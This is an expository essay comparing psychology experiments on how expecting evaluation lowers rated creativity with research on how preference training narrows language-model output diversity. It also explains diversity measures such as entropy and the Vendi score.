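# Expected evaluation in people and preference training in language models: do both narrow creative output in the same way?

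## The two findings and the argument that joins them

People who expect others to judge their work often produce work that experts rate as less creative. Psychologists have studied this effect since the late 1970s as part of the social psychology of creativity, a field that Teresa Amabile helped to found. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reported that training the models to match human preferences makes their answers less varied, which looks like a similar effect. Both findings involve creative output and a judge, and some writers now hold that the same process produces both effects.

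The finding about people is easiest to see in an experiment with poems, reported in *Social Influences on Creativity* (Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield, 1984). Forty-eight women students at Brandeis University came to a laboratory for what they thought was a study of handwriting. Each had 20 minutes to write a five-line poem that began and ended with the word "Joy", with two adjectives in the second line, three verb forms in the third and a free phrase or sentence in the fourth. Half the students heard that expert judges would rate the poem's content as well as its handwriting, and that they would receive a copy of the evaluation by mail. The other half heard nothing about judges. The experimenter told all the students that a high school teacher would later use the poems, without names, in class, so that everyone would attempt a proper poem. Ten poets then rated every poem independently.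 Judged creativity, the average of such ratings, was about 17 on a 40-point scale for the students who expected judges and about 23 for the others.

For language models, the standard illustration is a joke. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a chatbot answering five identical requests for a joke about coffee. Each time, it answers that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Early chatbots also repeated jokes. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) reports that 25 jokes made up about 90% of those collected from ChatGPT, and the four most common made up more than half. A user who asks only once won't notice the repetition, because output diversity is a property of a set of answers.

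### Motivation and the components of creativity

Creativity researchers of the 1950s and 1960s mostly studied exceptional people and how they differed from everyone else. Amabile and Pillemer (2012), in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, recall that the journals and autobiographies of famous writers and scientists made Amabile doubt this approach as a graduate student. The writers and scientists described good days and bad days, which often varied with the pressures around them. Unlike talent, a person's reasons for working can change from one day to the next.

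Psychologists sort such reasons into two kinds. Intrinsic motivation comes from finding the task itself interesting, enjoyable or challenging, while extrinsic motivation comes from something outside the task, such as pay, a deadline or a judge's good opinion. Amabile (1985), in *Motivation and Creativity*, lists the expectation of evaluation as an extrinsic goal in her definition, alongside the promise of reward. To find clear examples of each kind, she asked 20 undergraduates to classify 30 reasons for writing. They consistently classified seven as intrinsic, such as liking to play with words and feeling relaxed when writing, and seven as extrinsic, such as wanting to impress one's writing teachers or having heard of a bestseller that made its author financially secure. A person can have both kinds of reasons for the same task, though one kind usually dominates.

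Machine learning researchers have borrowed the phrase "intrinsic motivation" and changed its meaning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that in this field it means a bonus that the training procedure gives for novelty. The procedure can measure novelty by how badly the program predicted what came next. The phrase refers to a quantity in a formula and doesn't imply interest or enjoyment.

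In psychology, motivation has its place in Amabile's componential theory of creativity, which she first published in 1983. The theory concerns open-ended tasks, those with no clear path to a solution, and it counts a product as creative when it is both new and appropriate to the task. A poem about joy qualifies as such a task and long division does not. Three components within the person determine how creative the result will be:

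- Domain-relevant skills are the knowledge, technique and talent that belong to a field. For a poet they would include vocabulary and an acquaintance with other poems.
- Creativity-relevant processes, which Amabile at first called skills, carry over from one field to another. They include taking a new perspective on a problem, tolerating ambiguity and breaking out of habitual "scripts".
- Task motivation is the narrowest component, since it can differ between two tasks in the same field. A painter may paint one scene because it matters to her and the next portrait because a client commissioned it.

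The theory requires all three components, and creativity should be highest when each is high. In *Creativity and Innovation in Organizations* (1996), Amabile says that the two kinds of skill determine what a person can do, while motivation determines what the person will do. In *Componential Theory of Creativity* (2012), Amabile adds a fourth component outside the person, the social environment.

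On this account, a remark about judges can change a student's reason for writing, though it cannot shrink her vocabulary in 20 minutes. Once the judges' opinion becomes her main reason, she has less cause to explore and more cause to settle for whatever will satisfy them. The poets then read a competent but less original poem.

Amabile originally hypothesized that intrinsic motivation helps creativity and extrinsic motivation harms it. She revised this in 1996, after a decade of further experiments. In the revised version, rewards and other outside motivators still harm creativity when people feel bribed or dictated to, but they may help when they confirm people's competence or help them go deeper into work that already excites them. Amabile says this principle is the most disputed part of her theory, though she holds that most studies support it.

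### How a language model is made

A language model writes text one piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece and draws one according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different answers, and the answers vary more when the model spreads its probabilities more widely. Every stage of training changes these probabilities.

Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text, which produces a base model. This training rewards only a close match with what people wrote, and nobody judges whether a passage is good. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions in the same style.

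Post-training covers all the training that comes after the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report, documents the whole development process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, and finally reinforcement learning, which is a common sequence.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. The training still rewards matching existing text, but human judgment now enters through the choice of that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples at this stage. The preference training after it used 150,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as accepted and the other as rejected.

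Preference training works from such comparisons. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read a limited sample of paired answers, each pair written for the same request, and pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and replace the human judges from then on. The reward model gives every answer a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the higher the estimated chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, which grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting point, helps keep the model from drifting toward strange text that happens to score well.

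Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or rounds of newly written answers. For each pair, it adjusts the language model so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. The Olmo 3 developers chose this method.

The judge in preference training does not have to be a person. Human comparisons are hard to collect in large numbers, and *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a proposal by Cui and colleagues to have language models construct the preference data instead. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 developers also generated some of their DPO training data by machine.

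The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, rewards correct answers rather than answers that people prefer. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can verify, such as math problems, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The Olmo 3 developers discarded problems that the model already solved too often, because it had little left to learn from them.

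### The argument and three ways to read it

The argument that joins the coffee joke to the poems has three premises:

1. Expected evaluation narrows people's creative output.
2. Preference training narrows the output of language models.
3. The narrowing in models comes about in the same way as the narrowing in people.

The claim about people rests on experiments like the one with the poems. The claim about models has wide support too, though researchers disagree about how much of the loss in diversity comes from preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a large drop at the fine-tuning stage in a different family of models. "Narrows" also refers to two different measurements, lower ratings for single poems and more repetition across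 many answers.

The two literatures connect only through the premise that expected evaluation and preference training narrow creative output in the same way. If that premise is true, what psychologists know about when evaluation harms creativity should help developers predict which kinds of training will harm it. *The Missing Drive*, a paper from a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, asserts a version of the premise, calling RLHF a "functional analog" of the extrinsic pressure in Amabile's theory. But "in the same way" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

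On the most demanding reading, the two effects have the same cause, so whatever happens in a student who expects judges also happens in a language model. If Amabile is right, the student shifts from intrinsic to extrinsic motivation, and the model would need something like an interest in the task that training could displace. Defenders of this reading must also account for a difference in timing, because the student knows about the judges while she writes, whereas the raters' choices have changed the model before it begins its answer. The cause in people is also uncertain. Students who expected judges were less satisfied with their poems, but they did not report less interest or enjoyment, and Amabile and her co-authors conceded that their evidence for a motivational cause was not "overwhelmingly convincing".

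A claim about functional role requires less similarity. Gills and lungs are different organs with different origins, yet both supply the blood with oxygen. *The Missing Drive* applies this approach to motivation, setting aside whether a model experiences anything and looking for mechanisms that play the role motivation plays in human creativity. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* similarly separates functionalist creativity, which depends on what a system produces, from ontological creativity, which depends on the underlying processes. It credits today's agents with only the functionalist kind, and only to a modest degree. But one mechanism can fit more than one role. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* starts from self-determination theory, which separates motivation by external rewards and pressures from motivation by values that a person has made their own. It classes RLHF with a reward model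 as the internalized kind because the system takes in a standard of evaluation. The same procedure can therefore count as outside pressure or as an inner standard, depending on the scheme, and a defender of the functional reading has to justify the choice.

On the weakest reading, "in the same way" means only that the two effects share a mathematical form. A cooling cup of tea and a decaying radioactive sample follow the same exponential curve, and nobody infers a common cause. For people, the relevant pattern is one the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed in 1965. He argued that the presence of others raises arousal, and that arousal makes a person's dominant response, the one they were already most likely to give, even more likely and the alternatives less likely. An experiment by Henchy and Glass in 1968 suggested that expecting expert evaluation strengthens the effect.

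In a language model the corresponding change is called sharpening. If a model tells one coffee joke 60% of the time, another 30% and a third 10%, squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The order is unchanged, but the third joke has almost disappeared. Zhang and colleagues derive this type of change from the RLHF objective, assuming that raters prefer familiar text when answers are equally good. The exponent, which is two in the example, rises with the strength of that preference and falls as developers increase the KL penalty. Zajonc stated his proposal in words and gave no exponent, so to compare the form of the two changes, we first have to ask whether people's responses shift by a similar rule.

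## What it means for output to become narrower

Zajonc's proposal is about how likely a person is to give each possible response, whereas the poets in Amabile's study rated finished poems one at a time. The variety of a model's repeated answers is a third quantity, and one of these can rise while another falls.

### Five things that can narrow

Judged creativity is a rating of a single work, and it doesn't measure how many ideas the author had. A poet whose poem is rated uncreative may have thought of six openings and kept the safest.

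Psychologists often study the range of a person's ideas with the alternate uses task, which asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object such as a brick. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) describes the usual scores: fluency is the number of responses, flexibility is the variety of categories they fall into, and originality is how rare they are. Someone who would use bricks to build a wall, a shed and a chimney is as fluent as someone who suggests a doorstop, a drum and a source of red pigment, but less flexible. Fluent people also tend to score high on originality, which makes the scores hard to separate. Fluency means little for a language model because whoever runs it can get more ideas, or longer ones, just by changing how they sample from it, as *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and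 colleagues, 2026) points out.

Variety across people is a property of a group, and each person needs to answer only once. With language models, researchers can measure variety across one model's repeated answers or across many models' answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that a model can lack the first kind and still add to the second. Parikh gave 105 models up to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The usual cheese was cheddar, but Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs, which made the answers more varied across models even though its own never changed. Phi-4 also stood out, with 32% of its answers given by no other model. Much of its distinctiveness disappeared, however, when Parikh had it give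 only its most probable answers.

### Measuring the variety of a set

Suppose we have sorted a set of answers into types, and a share pᵢ of the answers belongs to type i. The entropy of the set is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all the answers are of one type, and it grows as the answers spread over more types or spread more evenly. Because entropy is hard to picture, ecologists measuring the diversity of species in a forest often convert it to e^H, the effective number of types. This number is one when there is only one type and five when there are five equally common types. The model that told its three coffee jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time had an effective number of about 2.5 jokes. Squaring the probabilities lowered that to about 1.8, although the model could still tell all three.

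The result depends on what counts as the same type. Tan and colleagues group two answers together when each implies the other, so a paraphrase doesn't count as a new idea. On 50 practical problems, they asked people which of two models showed the wider range of ideas. Entropy over these groups agreed with people's choices better than counts of distinct words and phrases did, with a kappa of 0.56 against 0.34 to 0.37 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

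Another approach does without types. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The mean pairwise distance of n texts averages the distance between embeddings over every pair:

MPD = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), with the sum over all pairs i < j

Here cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The measure is simple and popular, but it levels off as variety grows. Suppose a very large set of texts contains k equally frequent types that have nothing in common. Two texts picked at random are of different types with probability 1 − 1/k, so the mean distance is 0.5 for two types, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999 for a thousand. If a group of writers lost nine tenths of its thousand types, the measure would fall by only 0.009.

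Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point to this weakness and propose a measure that combines similarity with the effective number. They start from a table K that lists how similar each of the n texts is to every other, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. They then divide the table by n and compute its eigenvalues λᵢ, which describe how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation. The eigenvalues add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

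VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score of n texts is n when they have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. Two poems with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 poems.

The choice of diversity measure can change the finding. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built sets of 10,000 items in which only one of these changed and checked whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to one component alone. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance, which did worse on sentences from Wikipedia than several alternatives, including the Vendi score. They tested single sentences, so the measures may rank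 differently on poems or stories, but many studies of creative output rely on mean pairwise distance or something close to it.

### Better poems of fewer kinds

Suppose five students write five poems with nothing in common, and raters give each poem a 5 out of 10. Another five students all hand in the same poem, and raters who see each copy separately give it an 8. The second group has a higher average rating, but its effective number of poems is one instead of five, and its mean pairwise distance is zero instead of one. An experimenter who recorded only ratings or only diversity would miss one of these differences.

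A single score can combine quality and variety, as in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024). If we simply multiply the average rating by the effective number, the five different poems get 25 and the repeated poem gets 8. That ranking would suit the editor of an anthology, but someone who needs one poem for a wedding would prefer the repeated poem, so no weighting is right for every use.

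In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) had Olmo 3 models write 16 stories for each prompt. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different stories, was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for two fully trained versions. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. In one trained version, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the mean pairwise distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so by wording alone, training would seem to have made the stories more diverse.

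Work can also be rated lower without being less varied. The students who expected judges received lower ratings for their "Joy" poems, but those poems may still have been quite different from one another. Average ratings can't show whether the two groups differed in variety.

### One forgetful writer or a thousand writers

To compare variety in people with variety in models, we also have to decide whether a model corresponds to one person or to a group. Imagine a writer who gets the same request a thousand times and forgets each poem as soon as she finishes it. Now imagine a thousand writers who each answer the request once. We can measure the variety in both sets of poems with the same formula, but the forgetful writer's poems differ only because she happens to think of different things each time. The thousand writers' poems also differ because the writers have different vocabularies, memories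 and tastes.

How much this matters depends on how far the writers overlap. Suppose each writer can produce three poems, all equally likely. The forgetful writer then has an effective number of about three, however often we ask her. If all thousand writers share the same three poems, the group's effective number is also three. If no two writers have a poem in common, it is three thousand. The last figure follows from Friedman and Dieng's proof that, for groups of equal size with nothing in common, the Vendi score of the whole is the number of groups times the geometric mean of their separate scores. A set of a thousand poems would understate that figure, since its score cannot exceed a thousand.

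In an earlier experiment, participants picked, from 88 colors, the one they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and later picked again. One person's two choices were generally closer together than the choices of two different people. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to reproduce this pattern with ten open models, simulating 150 participants per model either by raising the randomness of its answers or by describing a different person in each request. No model came near the human pattern, and models trained on preferences (from people or from other models) generally did worse than their counterparts without that training.

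An unchanged model that gets the same request in a thousand fresh conversations is most like the forgetful writer. On this view, it is unfair to compare its answers with those of a thousand people, since one person with no memory might repeat herself just as much. Many studies still make this comparison. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and models describe abstract concepts, matched ten participants with ten samples from one model and noted that the two were not equivalent. Pooling 21 models did not remove the difference from people. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports that 34 models, alone or combined, varied less than people in a word-listing task, and Parikh found that models as a group were more concentrated than people in 18 of 20 categories. Comparing one model with many people therefore can't fully explain the difference. Separately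 trained models also share much of their vocabulary and many of their most common answers.

For some purposes the thousand writers are the right comparison anyway. If a thousand people ask one model for a story idea, a thousand draws from a single source replace ideas that would have come from a thousand heads. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, build a measure on this reasoning. They compute the average similarity between pairs of unaided human outputs, κ(H), and between pairs of outputs from one model, κ(A), and take the ratio

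ρ = (1 − κ(A)) / (1 − κ(H))

A ratio of 1 or more means that the model's outputs are no more similar to each other than people's are. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 1 on stories, advertising slogans and alternative uses of objects. Raising the randomness or giving the model a range of personalities could bring the ratio closer to 1.

Azad and Baten ask what happens to a culture when many people use one model, whereas the argument about expected evaluation concerns a single writer. A base model is hard to compare with a single writer because it learned from the writing of a vast number of people, and each of its answers may imitate a different one. Sampling from it repeatedly could be more like polling a crowd than like questioning one writer who forgets her earlier answers. If preference training then gives the model one consistent voice, much of the lost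 variety may be variety between the writers it used to imitate. A student who expects to be judged can't lose this kind of variety, because she is only one writer. A group of students could lose it if they all aimed at what they thought the same judges liked, but an experimenter would have to compare their poems with one another to find out.

### When AI help makes people's stories alike

The best-known experiment to measure both ratings and variety compared people writing with and without help from a model. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without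 knowing which writers had access to the model. Compared with the stories people wrote alone, novelty ratings were 5.4% higher with access to one idea and 8.1% higher with access to up to five.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea from the model and 0.72 with five. These increases are small on that scale, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range among stories written alone. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using the model but together they produce a narrower set of stories.

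Later work supports the pattern. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI help raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. But the loss may come from everyone using the same source in the same way. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving writers plot ideas from ten different AI personas, and the resulting stories were as diverse as stories written without AI.

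The original experiment is weak evidence about preference training because no group of writers got ideas from a base model. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison by Padmakumar and He in which essays that people wrote with an RLHF-trained model were less diverse than essays they wrote with a base model.

### Counting only the good outputs

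Shypula and colleagues themselves object to the way most studies count. Random strings of text are as diverse as text can be, and nobody wants them, so a model may score high on diversity because much of what it writes is broken. They propose to count only outputs that are both good and different. If a model produces K outputs for a request, its effective semantic diversity is

(number of valid outputs with distinct meanings) / K

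The study used 108 programming tasks that specified a program's input but not what it should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results on all of those inputs. No such test exists for stories, so a language model judged the quality and similarity of responses to 100 story prompts.

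Preference training reduced diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning when diversity was measured by embedding distance alone, in line with most earlier work. The result reversed under the new measure, with the preference-trained models more diverse than both the fine-tuned and the base models, for programs and for stories. In a hypothetical example, a model that writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, scores 0.25. A model that writes 24 valid programs out of 32, but of only 12 kinds, scores 0.375, although half of its valid programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in the programming tasks, where the preference-trained models repeated themselves more among their valid programs than the fine-tuned models did.

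Some lost diversity is only lost mistakes, and the share seems to vary by task. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained in a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained in a set of short programming problems. For some requests, mistakes are hardly possible. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, although any other city would be just as valid.

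The closest counterpart in a model to the variety of the students' poems is its variety among valid outputs. A student who can follow the instructions for a five-line poem rarely produces the equivalent of a program that crashes, so expecting to be judged can remove few outright failures. Measured by variety among valid outputs, preference training did narrow the programs that Shypula and colleagues collected.

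## Experiments on expected evaluation and creative work

Most of the evidence on people consists of creativity ratings, not counts of different outputs. A psychologist changes what participants expect to happen to their work, collects one poem or collage from each, and asks judges to rate how creative it is. Poems can't be scored against a correct answer, so the reliability of the results depends on the quality of the judging.

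### Measuring creativity by agreement

Early creativity researchers relied mostly on paper-and-pencil tests, which are good at telling individuals apart. This is a drawback in experiments on how a situation affects people, because large individual differences can hide the effect. As Amabile and Pillemer recount, Amabile introduced the consensual assessment technique in 1982 to get around this problem. People who know the field judge each work independently, without a list of criteria, and the work is creative to the extent that they agree it is. Baer (1997), in *Gender Differences in the Effects of Anticipated Evaluation on Creativity*, told the judges of some schoolchildren's writing that "what creativity means to you can remain a mystery".

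A task judged this way has to be open-ended and produce something a judge can readily assess, and it shouldn't depend much on skills that some participants have and others lack. Amabile fixed the form of the "Joy" poem, along with its first and last lines, partly for this reason. The judges need experience in the field. They rate the works relative to one another, not against an outside standard, so scores can only be compared within an experiment.

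Researchers check the ratings by how well the judges agree. If r is the average correlation between two judges' ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n judges:

R = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With a reliability of 1, another panel of the same kind would be expected to reproduce the scores exactly. Amabile and Pillemer treat 0.70 as the minimum. The ten poets who read the "Joy" poems reached 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.40 between any two of them. Individual poets disagreed a good deal, but averaging their scores largely cancelled out their differences in taste. A panel of three such poets would have fallen just short of 0.70.

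High reliability alone doesn't show what the judges agreed about. They may have responded to skill or neatness and called it creativity, so some experimenters collect separate ratings of technical quality. The choice of judges matters too. When 106 nonexperts and ten experts rated the same 205 poems, the nonexperts agreed poorly with the experts and with one another. Cseh and Jeffries point out in *A scattered CAT* that the technique's reliability depends on procedural choices like these, although researchers often treat it as a "gold standard".

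### Collages for experts and collages for prizes

In the first experiment to show the effect, which Amabile published in 1979, university women made paper collages. Some expected art experts to evaluate their work and expected to see the evaluations, while others expected no evaluation. The evaluation condition had several versions, but judges generally rated the collages of the women who expected evaluation as less creative and technically weaker.

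The exception was a group of women who expected the experts to evaluate creativity in particular and who received specific instructions for making a creative collage. Their collages were rated more creative than those of women who had the same instructions but did not expect evaluation. Amabile argues that the instructions turned an open-ended task into one with a clear path to a solution, so we can learn little about creativity in the proper sense from the result. That is reasonable as theory, but it is hard to reconcile with the consensual definition, under which a collage is creative if the judges agree that it is. The result could equally mean that expecting to be judged harms people who don't know how to please the judges and helps people who do. Expected evaluation also lowered interest in the activity, even among the women with instructions.

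For her 1982 study, Amabile held two "art parties" at her apartment complex in Palo Alto, California, and invited girls to one or the other at random, as she recalls in *How your work environment influences your creativity* (2020). After games and snacks, the girls made "silly" paper collages. Each party had three toys as prizes. The Saturday group heard that a raffle would decide who got the toys, while the Sunday group heard that the three adults running the party would judge the collages and pick the winners. Art students, who did not know which collage came from which day, rated Saturday's as significantly more creative.

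The girls at the Sunday party faced judges, rivals and a prize that depended on the judging, so the study can't isolate the effect of expected evaluation. And with only one party per condition, a quarrel on Sunday afternoon could have looked like an effect of competition. Saturday's collages also showed greater variability, which makes this one of the few early experiments to bear on variety. But variability can also increase because the best collages are better and the worst are worse, without there being more kinds of collage.

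### Poems in company and collages beside a mirror

The study with the "Joy" poems was one of two experiments that Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield presented in 1984 and published in 1990. To separate the effect of expecting to be judged from the effect of other people's presence, they had half of the 48 students write alone and half write in groups of four, in chairs about three feet apart. Half of the students in each arrangement expected judges to evaluate their poems.

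In the other experiment, 40 women at the same university volunteered for what they thought was a study of mood. Each had 15 minutes to make a collage that conveyed "silliness". Half worked beside a one-way mirror and believed that people behind it could see them. For the rest, a heavy curtain covered the mirror. Women in the evaluation conditions heard that four art students would evaluate their collages, either while watching from behind the mirror or afterwards in a room down the hall, and that they would get a copy of the evaluations before they left. Women with an audience but no evaluation heard that any noise from the next room came from students whose eyes were adapting to the dark for a vision experiment. Nobody was actually watching. Ten artists later rated every collage for creativity and, separately, for technical quality.

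The mean creativity ratings were as follows:

| | No evaluation expected | Evaluation expected |
|---|---|---|
| Poems, writing alone | 22.48 | 17.29 |
| Poems, writing in a group of four | 23.76 | 16.20 |
| Collages, no audience | 24.28 | 19.18 |
| Collages, supposed audience | 20.62 | 17.36 |

Ratings were lower with expected evaluation in every row. The test statistics that Amabile and her co-authors report imply a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations for the poems and 0.85 for the collages. A random poem by a student who expected no judges would have a roughly 78% chance of being rated higher than a random poem by a student who expected them. These effects are large, but the samples are too small to estimate them precisely. For the poems, a gap of about 0.5 to 1.7 standard deviations would fit the data reasonably well.

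The presence of other people made no difference to the poems. The supposed audience lowered the ratings of the collages somewhat, but not significantly, and this drop may have been an effect of evaluation, since women with the supposedly indifferent audience still reported some concern about being judged. Expected evaluation did not affect the technical quality of the collages, so the women who expected judges had apparently not just done worse at everything. But technical quality did fall in the 1979 experiment, and Amabile and her co-authors left this discrepancy for later research.

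The students in the control group for the poems also knew about the high school teacher, so they did not write in complete privacy. The experiment therefore compares an anonymous classroom reading with a personal evaluation by experts.

### What the experimenters did not measure

The experimenters did not measure risk-taking, so these results don't show that people played safe. They never asked the students which ideas they had rejected, or had them choose between a safe design and a risky one. A poem may get a low rating because its author settled for a familiar image or because she tried a strange one that didn't work, and the average rating doesn't show which.

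The experimenters also didn't measure how similar the poems or collages within each group were, so the two experiments offer almost no evidence about whether expected evaluation makes creative work more repetitive.

The participants in all these experiments were also women or girls. Baer (1998), in *Gender Differences in the Effects of Extrinsic Motivation on Creativity*, explains that women tended to make more creative collages than men in Amabile's early work, so Amabile tested mostly women to keep this difference from complicating her results. She later stopped, partly because she "did not wish to develop a social psychology of female creativity".

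The samples are also small. With 24 students in each group, a difference must be nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect it, and an estimate that did reach significance would be about three times the true effect or more. When journals prefer significant results, a literature of small experiments can make an effect look much larger than it is.

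Some attempts to find the effect have failed. In a dissertation, *The influence of personality traits and evaluation expectation on creativity*, students who expected evaluation did not score significantly lower than a control group, and none of the predicted interactions with personality appeared. One explanation it offers is that the participants were college students, not artists, and may have cared too little about the tasks for evaluation to matter. That explanation isn't very convincing, because Amabile's participants were college students too. The dissertation's small sample and departures from Amabile's instructions are better reasons not to rely on its result.

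### Girls and boys

Baer asked whether the effect might be limited to the kinds of people experimenters had mostly tested. The participants were 66 girls and 62 boys, aged 13 and 14, in the eighth grade of a New Jersey school. Each first wrote an ungraded poem and story, which the teachers promised not to evaluate. Several days later, a visitor whom the children believed to be a specialist from the state's education department asked them for another poem and story. The children were told that experts would evaluate this work and that the evaluations would go to their current teachers and next year's teachers.

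Three published poets rated the poems, and three published writers rated the stories, on a scale from 1 to 5. The girls' average rating fell from 3.01 to 2.62 when they expected evaluation. The boys' average barely changed, from 2.64 to 2.66.

All the children wrote first without expecting evaluation and then expecting it, because being evaluated once would have led them to expect it again. Boredom in the second round could therefore have lowered the ratings, although it would have had to affect the girls and not the boys. The girls' ratings also had more room to fall, since they began well above the boys' and ended level with them. Ratings of the stories dropped from 2.91 to 2.57, while ratings of the poems dropped only from 2.74 to 2.71. This less noticed result is harder to fit into the usual account, because Amabile's students wrote poems and the drop in her experiment was large. Baer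 had not predicted the difference between stories and poems and declined to interpret it.

Baer then repeated the comparison with collages, using 35 girls and 35 boys from the seventh and eighth grades. Each child took part in only one condition, so the order of conditions could not affect the results. Girls averaged 3.32 when they expected no evaluation and 2.49 when they expected it, while boys averaged 2.86 and 2.93. Baer also cites an unpublished experiment by Conti, Collins and Picariello (1995), in which competition lowered girls' creativity but not boys'.

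Younger children did not follow the pattern. Among 81 second-graders, girls' ratings were nearly the same without expected evaluation (2.73) and with it (2.65), while boys' ratings were higher with it (3.19) than without it (2.64). The difference for boys was only just significant when tested alone, and girls and boys did not differ significantly in how they responded to expected evaluation. Baer suggests that expecting evaluation may have prompted some effort from children who would otherwise have made little.

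Baer assigned whole classes to the conditions, two to each, and analyzed the children as individuals, so one lively class can raise a condition's average. This is especially concerning for the second-graders, whose classes all had different teachers. Still, the middle school results for writing and collages agree well enough that it isn't safe to assume Amabile's findings apply equally to boys, let alone to men.

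Baer's figures also allow a rough check on whether expecting evaluation makes people's work more uniform in quality. When girls expected to be judged, the standard deviation of the ratings of their work fell slightly in the writing study, from 1.05 to 0.97, but rose slightly in the collage study, from 0.83 to 0.93, so there is no sign that evaluation consistently narrowed the range of quality.

### Advice, grades and skill

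Shalley and Perry-Smith (2001) compared informational evaluation, which participants expect to tell them something useful about their performance, with controlling evaluation, which they see as a way of monitoring them. Amabile and Pillemer report that creativity and intrinsic motivation were both significantly higher among participants who expected informational evaluation. But this comparison can't show whether either kind of evaluation is better or worse than none.

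In one of Baer's studies, a visitor told two classes of seventh-graders that he was an art educator with a tool for giving students feedback on their strengths. He said the feedback would be positive and their collages would not be graded. Two other classes made collages without any mention of feedback. Creativity ratings averaged 2.29 for girls who expected feedback and 3.00 for girls who did not. Boys averaged 2.86 when they expected feedback and 2.80 when they did not.

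Baer reads this as a milder effect than that of graded evaluation, because the difference among the girls just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). That seems generous. The girls' ratings were 0.71 points lower when they expected feedback from a friendly stranger, compared with 0.83 points lower when they expected graded evaluation from an official one, and a sample of 27 girls is too small to distinguish the two effects. Baer does point out that a stranger who promises feedback differs from a trusted teacher who has given it before, and much of the evidence Amabile cites for the benefits of constructive feedback comes from workplace interviews and questionnaires.

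The effect may also depend on skill. Conti and Amabile (1995) measured computer science students' programming skill separately from the creativity of their programs. When they expected evaluation, skilled students wrote less creative programs and unskilled students wrote more creative ones. This would fit Baer's second-grade boys if we count seven-year-olds as unskilled at collages, but then we'd have to explain why the girls in the same classes did not improve.

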